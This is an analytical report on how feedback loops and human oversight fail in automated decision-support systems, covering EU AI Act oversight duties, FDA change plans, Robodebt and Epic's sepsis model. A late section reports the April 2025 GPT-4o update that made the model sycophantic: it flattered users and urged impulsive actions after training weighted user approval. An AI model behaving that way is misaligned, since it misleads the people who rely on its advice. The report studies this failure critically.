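El Arab and colleagues conclude that monitoring is easier to act on when it is linked to a way of correcting problems. This is plausible, but they base it on a pattern across different kinds of study, not on a comparison of hospitals with and without such a link. They found almost no trials of monitoring systems or response plans. They also included only peer-reviewed studies in English, so they may have missed good monitoring that hospitals and developers never published.

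*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) reviews the narrower question of how clinicians' feedback can change a system after deployment. The reviewers selected 15 studies from 3,466 search results. Five used experts' feedback to retrain the model, while the other ten let people review or override the outputs without changing the model.

Not all five studies provide evidence from real deployments. One tested a prototype on a synthetic dataset and kidney cancer data, and another involved clinicians during the model's development. The reviewers also note a lack of rigorous prospective studies of such systems in clinical use. The five studies therefore show several ways to gather clinicians' corrections but provide little evidence about whether those corrections help patients or sustain clinicians' trust.

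### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements for decision-support systems to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or help decide which emergency patients to treat first, as well as many medical devices. A system that forecasts a shop's sales is not normally high-risk.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".

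Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which makes this one of the few legal provisions that directly concern calibrated trust. The article does not require settings that users can adjust, so a caseworker who can reject any score but can't change how the software calculates it has the control that the article demands.

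Article 26 requires the operator to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system according to them, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities, and suspend use. A model can become considerably less useful before it poses such a risk.

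The Act is less explicit about whether people have time for oversight. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article that names four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Article 26 mentions competence and authority, and Article 14 covers the ability to intervene, but time is covered only if it counts as "support". BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that this work would fall to clinicians whose time and attention are already stretched. An operator could appoint a qualified nurse to oversee a model without giving the nurse time to do it.

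Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. If a system continues to learn after release, the developer must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take steps to deal with any that occur.

This clause requires action in the system's design, but it may not cover every harmful loop. It applies clearly to software that updates itself from its users' decisions, but less clearly to a fixed model that a developer replaces once a year with a version trained on newer records. A fixed model can still change clinicians' decisions, and so alter the records used to train the next version.

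Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data that operators provide, and to document a plan for doing so. This article covers only monitoring and documentation, but others require developers to act on problems. Article 20, for example, requires a developer that finds its system no longer complies with the Act to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The Act doesn't set a numerical performance limit for most systems, so whether a developer must act depends largely on the accuracy it promised and the alarm limits in its plan.

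### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Developers usually need a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from untested updates but can delay the repair of a model that has drifted.

Since 2022, US law has allowed a developer to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. For example, a developer of X-ray software might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The plan would specify the images to use, the accuracy the new version must reach and how hospitals will learn about the change. If the new version passes the planned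 tests, the developer can release it without another submission to the FDA; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

Such a plan sets out a response agreed in advance. It allows the developer to make a change but does not generally require it to. The plan can cover only specific changes that the FDA has reviewed, and the device must keep its intended use.

Some decision-support software is exempt from these rules. A 2016 law exempts certain software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Simple alerts based on written rules often qualify for this exemption.

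### What developers must disclose to US hospitals

ONC's rules for certified record software cover predictive tools whether or not the FDA regulates them. Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, the data it learned from, how well it performs, how its developer tested it, and how it would be maintained and monitored. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also includes uses outside the tool's scope among the attributes. In a letter about the plan to abolish the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

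The October 2026 rule that removes this requirement cuts fewer certification criteria than ONC had proposed. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the disclosure requirement formally remains in force in early December.

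The law firm Reed Smith reports that, when proposing the change, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation. The experiments on visible evidence give the first reason some support, because explanations of a model often failed to improve people's decisions. But those experiments tested information given to the person making each decision. A committee choosing between two products could use the disclosures to reject a model that its developer had never tested on children. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that the change weakens oversight when it should be stronger, and notes that the requirement was the first federal transparency rule for predictive AI in certified record software.

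The disclosure rule mainly required documentation. A developer could comply by reporting poor performance, and hospitals did not have to read the report. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools, which came closer to requiring action, but the proposal would also remove that duty. Once the disclosure requirement ends, hospitals can still write the same questions into their purchase contracts. Large hospital groups probably have enough bargaining power to get answers, but small independent hospitals may not.

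### Whether a user may adjust a setting

Adjusting an alert threshold can change a model's errors as much as a new version would, so regulators have a reason to care who adjusts it.

Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after deployment, changes that the developer planned and documented in that assessment don't count. An operator that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties. The table applies these rules, and the FDA's, to four changes a hospital might make. Except for overrides, the answers are interpretations of the general rules and would depend on the product.

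| What the hospital changes | EU AI Act | FDA rules for devices |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Allowed, and a high-risk system must make it possible | Normally allowed, because the clinician makes the decision |
| A threshold, within a range the developer tested | Probably not a substantial modification | Probably normal use of the approved device |
| A threshold, outside that range | Possibly a substantial modification | Possibly outside the approval |
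| The model, by retraining it on local patients | Probably a substantial modification unless the developer planned for it | May need a new review unless an approved plan covers it |

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* raises the same problem. It proposes that clinicians adjust thresholds, inputs or other selected controls while the trained model stays fixed, which would be faster than retraining and easier to reverse. However, the reviewers warn that extensive changes to a model's internal controls may conflict with its approval as a fixed product, and that repeated changes without records could require new tests. They recommend limits on each adjustment, a log of every change and automatic checks for unusual outputs. They have not tested this in a hospital, and they expect it to take more of clinicians' attention than a simple override.

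A hospital that wants its staff to control an alert threshold should ask the developer, before buying the software, what range of thresholds it has tested and how many patients the model misses at each end of that range. If the developer has tested only one threshold, the hospital can still override individual alerts, but it would take a legal and clinical risk by changing the threshold.

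## Incidents in which feedback was ignored or followed too readily

Organisations sometimes don't act on good evidence that their software is failing, or act quickly on misleading evidence. Three incidents are unusually well documented, because a public inquiry examined Australia's Robodebt scheme, university researchers tested a sepsis model sold by the US company Epic, and OpenAI published its own explanation of a faulty ChatGPT update.

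### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. People who worked while claiming benefits often had to report their income every fortnight, because it affected their payments. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these covered longer periods. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains that the software spread each figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the department assumed an overpayment, added a 10% fee and started to recover the money.

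Averaging works only for people with a steady income. In a hypothetical example, someone earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings of A$15,600 average A$600 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of A$225 for each fortnight on benefits. The person owes nothing but is assessed as owing A$2,925, or about A$3,218 with the fee.

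Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies and often contacted the person and the employer. Robodebt mostly ran online without these officers, who might have overridden a wrong result, so it was closer to full automation than to decision support.

The fullest account is the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). The table combines its findings with Kyrou's summary and a government statement.

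| Date | Signal | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law | Went ahead without changing the law |
| End of 2016 | The scheme faced heavy public criticism | Continued |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful | Neither appealed nor changed the method |
| May 2018 | An internal recommendation warned that challenging a ruling could undermine the whole scheme | Continued |
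| Late 2019 | The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful | Stopped basing debts on averages alone, then ended the scheme in 2020 |

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the inquiry found no evidence that it passed this on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the inquiry that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

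The clearest feedback came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions, and in about 114 it accepted averaging in the circumstances. People who appeal are not typical of everyone with a debt, so these figures can't show how many debts were wrong, but the legal objection didn't depend on who appealed.

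In the March 2017 case, the tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers then found no grounds to challenge the ruling or other unfavourable decisions. The department still kept averaging incomes, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

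Each ruling worked like an override, correcting one person's debt but leaving the software running for everyone else. First-level decisions were not published, so the next person to appeal would not have known about them, and the department did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. An appeal to the second level would probably have produced a public decision. The May 2018 recommendation advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

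The people with the most authority to act did not always see the evidence. The inquiry found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the unfavourable rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted never reading a 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were legally unenforceable. But better internal reporting might not have been enough. The preface to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes public servants anxious to please ministers who wanted savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

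The decision to stop relying on averages came almost five years after the first legal advice and 32 months after Carney's ruling. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled the debts based on averaging. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

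These payments compensate people for harm and don't measure their trust. People on benefits who distrusted the scheme also had little power to stop it, because they couldn't refuse to take part. The department could still deduct a disputed debt from their next payment. By contrast, when a retailer's buyers ignore its forecasts, the retailer at least finds out that something is wrong.

The inquiry recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions, and that senior officials receive significant tribunal rulings. Kyrou describes a bill to replace the tribunal with a new one that would have to publish important decisions and report systemic problems to ministers, and could compel a department to attend. A senior panel could also issue rulings that other members would have to take into account. Kyrou thinks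 these changes would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible for the legal fault, which a single published ruling could have exposed. It is less clear that a tribunal would catch a statistical fault, because each case contains only one person's records.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and each could choose the score that triggers an alert.

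As with other alerts, doctors rarely learned of the misses, so someone had to compare the scores with patients' records to find them. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody had published an independent test of the model before 2021, and that hospitals did not have to report to a central body when faulty AI affected a patient's care.

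Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The probability that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This was substantially worse than Epic, the model's developer, had reported.

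The model also found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The last point is reasonable, since a hospital might think 38 checks worthwhile to treat one patient sooner, provided its staff kept responding to the alerts.

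The objection to the threshold is weaker. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. The 0.63 figure summarises the model's performance across all thresholds, so choosing a different one can't improve it. Hospitals could adjust the threshold, but they could only reduce missed patients by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse.

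Part of the problem was the model's training data. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic trained it on billing codes, which are often inaccurate, and defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened. The model's scores also reflected, to some extent, what doctors already suspected. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had begun treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

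Results varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the original model with ranking scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan's study therefore gave other hospitals good reason to test the model, but they couldn't use it to predict their own results.

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the software sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the study. Doctors' loss of trust therefore did not always lead their employers to replace the model.

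### Epic's redesign and how well it works

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in the second half of 2022. It used a widely accepted definition of sepsis, and STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. The critical study may not have prompted the new version, since Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared.

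In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had trained it on local records. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | Ranking score (guessing = 0.5) | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded because there was no early blood count |
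|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's ranking scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

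A hospital can't just copy another's threshold. Michigan would have missed more patients at Emory's threshold of 37 than it did at its own threshold of 14. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a reliable score. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's.

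False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts about the same patient, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The new version's alerts were active during the study, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look better than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion less likely.

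Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. Its ranking score was 0.89 under the definition it had learned, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its ranking score did not fall when the researchers removed predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed those made after an order for lactic acid, another test for sepsis. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the original did, though it may still depend on them somewhat.

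Two independent groups have measured an improvement from the redesign, but neither measured whether doctors trusted the new alerts more or whether fewer patients died.

### The GPT-4o update

Although ChatGPT is a general chatbot rather than a system designed to support one kind of decision, OpenAI found that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

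OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that scores a model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

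A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone describes a foolish plan to leave a job. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 6 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If w is the weight on approval and the rest goes to quality, the scores are

frank answer: 8(1 − w) + 6w = 8 − 2w

flattering answer: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

Training favours the frank answer as long as approval has less than half the weight. Above that, it favours flattery, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

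OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse in some cases. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these favourable results, and later called this "the wrong call".

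The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the company had just added to the training. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Only the testers applied a different standard, but their doubts were vague compared with the numerical ratings.

OpenAI acted quickly once the update was public. It monitored feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it built and operated the system, whereas each hospital had to decide separately what to do about Epic's model. Central control had also allowed OpenAI to roll out the faulty update within two days to a service with 500 million weekly users.

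Evidence about trust after the GPT-4o sycophancy incident is anecdotal. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, but later compared its fuller account to a good report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a list of changes before each update and the option to decline the update.

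OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B results look good. Both measures address the fault directly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. More choice could help people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it could use the same control to get more of it.

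### Why the same thing could happen to an advice system

A decision-support system can develop the same fault if its developer trains it on users' approval. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia and the software suggests a blood clot. The doctor can click "not helpful" immediately, but the right diagnosis may take days to emerge and may never be linked to the click. A model trained on these clicks would learn to suggest what the doctor already believes. Doctors might trust it more as it agreed with them more often, but it would become least useful when they were wrong.

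The risk of following feedback too readily is smaller for a model that learns only from patients' recorded outcomes, although its own warnings can distort those records. The risk is greatest for systems that produce text, because a reply can please the reader through its tone as well as its content.

Developers should still pay attention to user feedback. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Alibaba's analysts learned from packers' behaviour but judged the new instructions partly by packing time. Developers can use feedback to find possible faults, but they may still need a separate measure, such as later diagnoses, to decide whether a change has fixed them.

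### Where each feedback loop broke down

| | Robodebt | Epic sepsis model | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Legal advice and tribunal rulings | Missed patients and false alarms in hospital records | Testers' doubts |
| Who saw it | Department lawyers and other officials | Researchers at one university, after a special study | Staff deciding on the release |
| Who could act | Ministers and senior officials | Epic, and each hospital for itself | OpenAI |
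| Time to action | Almost five years from the first legal advice | About four years from release to a new version | Four days from the start of the release to the start of its withdrawal |
| Why action was late or wrong | Rulings corrected single debts, and officials avoided a public test | Few people could see the model's misses | The company treated approval as a measure of quality |

More feedback would not have solved all three problems. There were already hundreds of rulings against Robodebt, and ending it required someone with the authority and the will to do so. Hospitals using Epic's model lacked measurements of the patients it missed, which user comments could not have supplied. OpenAI had plenty of feedback and a fast way to act on it, so more ratings would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

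Outside scrutiny was important in both of the slower cases. A court could make a finding that the Australian government could not treat as applying to only one person, and Michigan's researchers could publish results that Epic disliked. But outside scrutiny often comes late. The Michigan study appeared 20 months after the last hospitalisation it covered.

### Limits of evidence from incidents

These incidents are known because something went badly wrong. They show that a particular kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened. They can't show how often feedback loops fail, because a hospital that repairs a broken data feed within a day doesn't cause a public inquiry.

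Hindsight also makes the right signal look more obvious than it was. OpenAI's testers were right to doubt the April update, but the value of such doubts depends on how often they are wrong. If testers had doubts about 20 updates and only four turned out to be harmful, blocking all 20 would have held back 16 sound ones. That could still be worthwhile if the harm were serious, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often testers' doubts are wrong.

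The accounts also differ in reliability. The Robodebt inquiry drew on internal emails and briefings, and questioned officials at public hearings. OpenAI chose what to disclose about its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how it weighed the testers' doubts. Reports of success have the opposite bias, since a hospital or company is more likely to report on a programme that worked than one it quietly abandoned.
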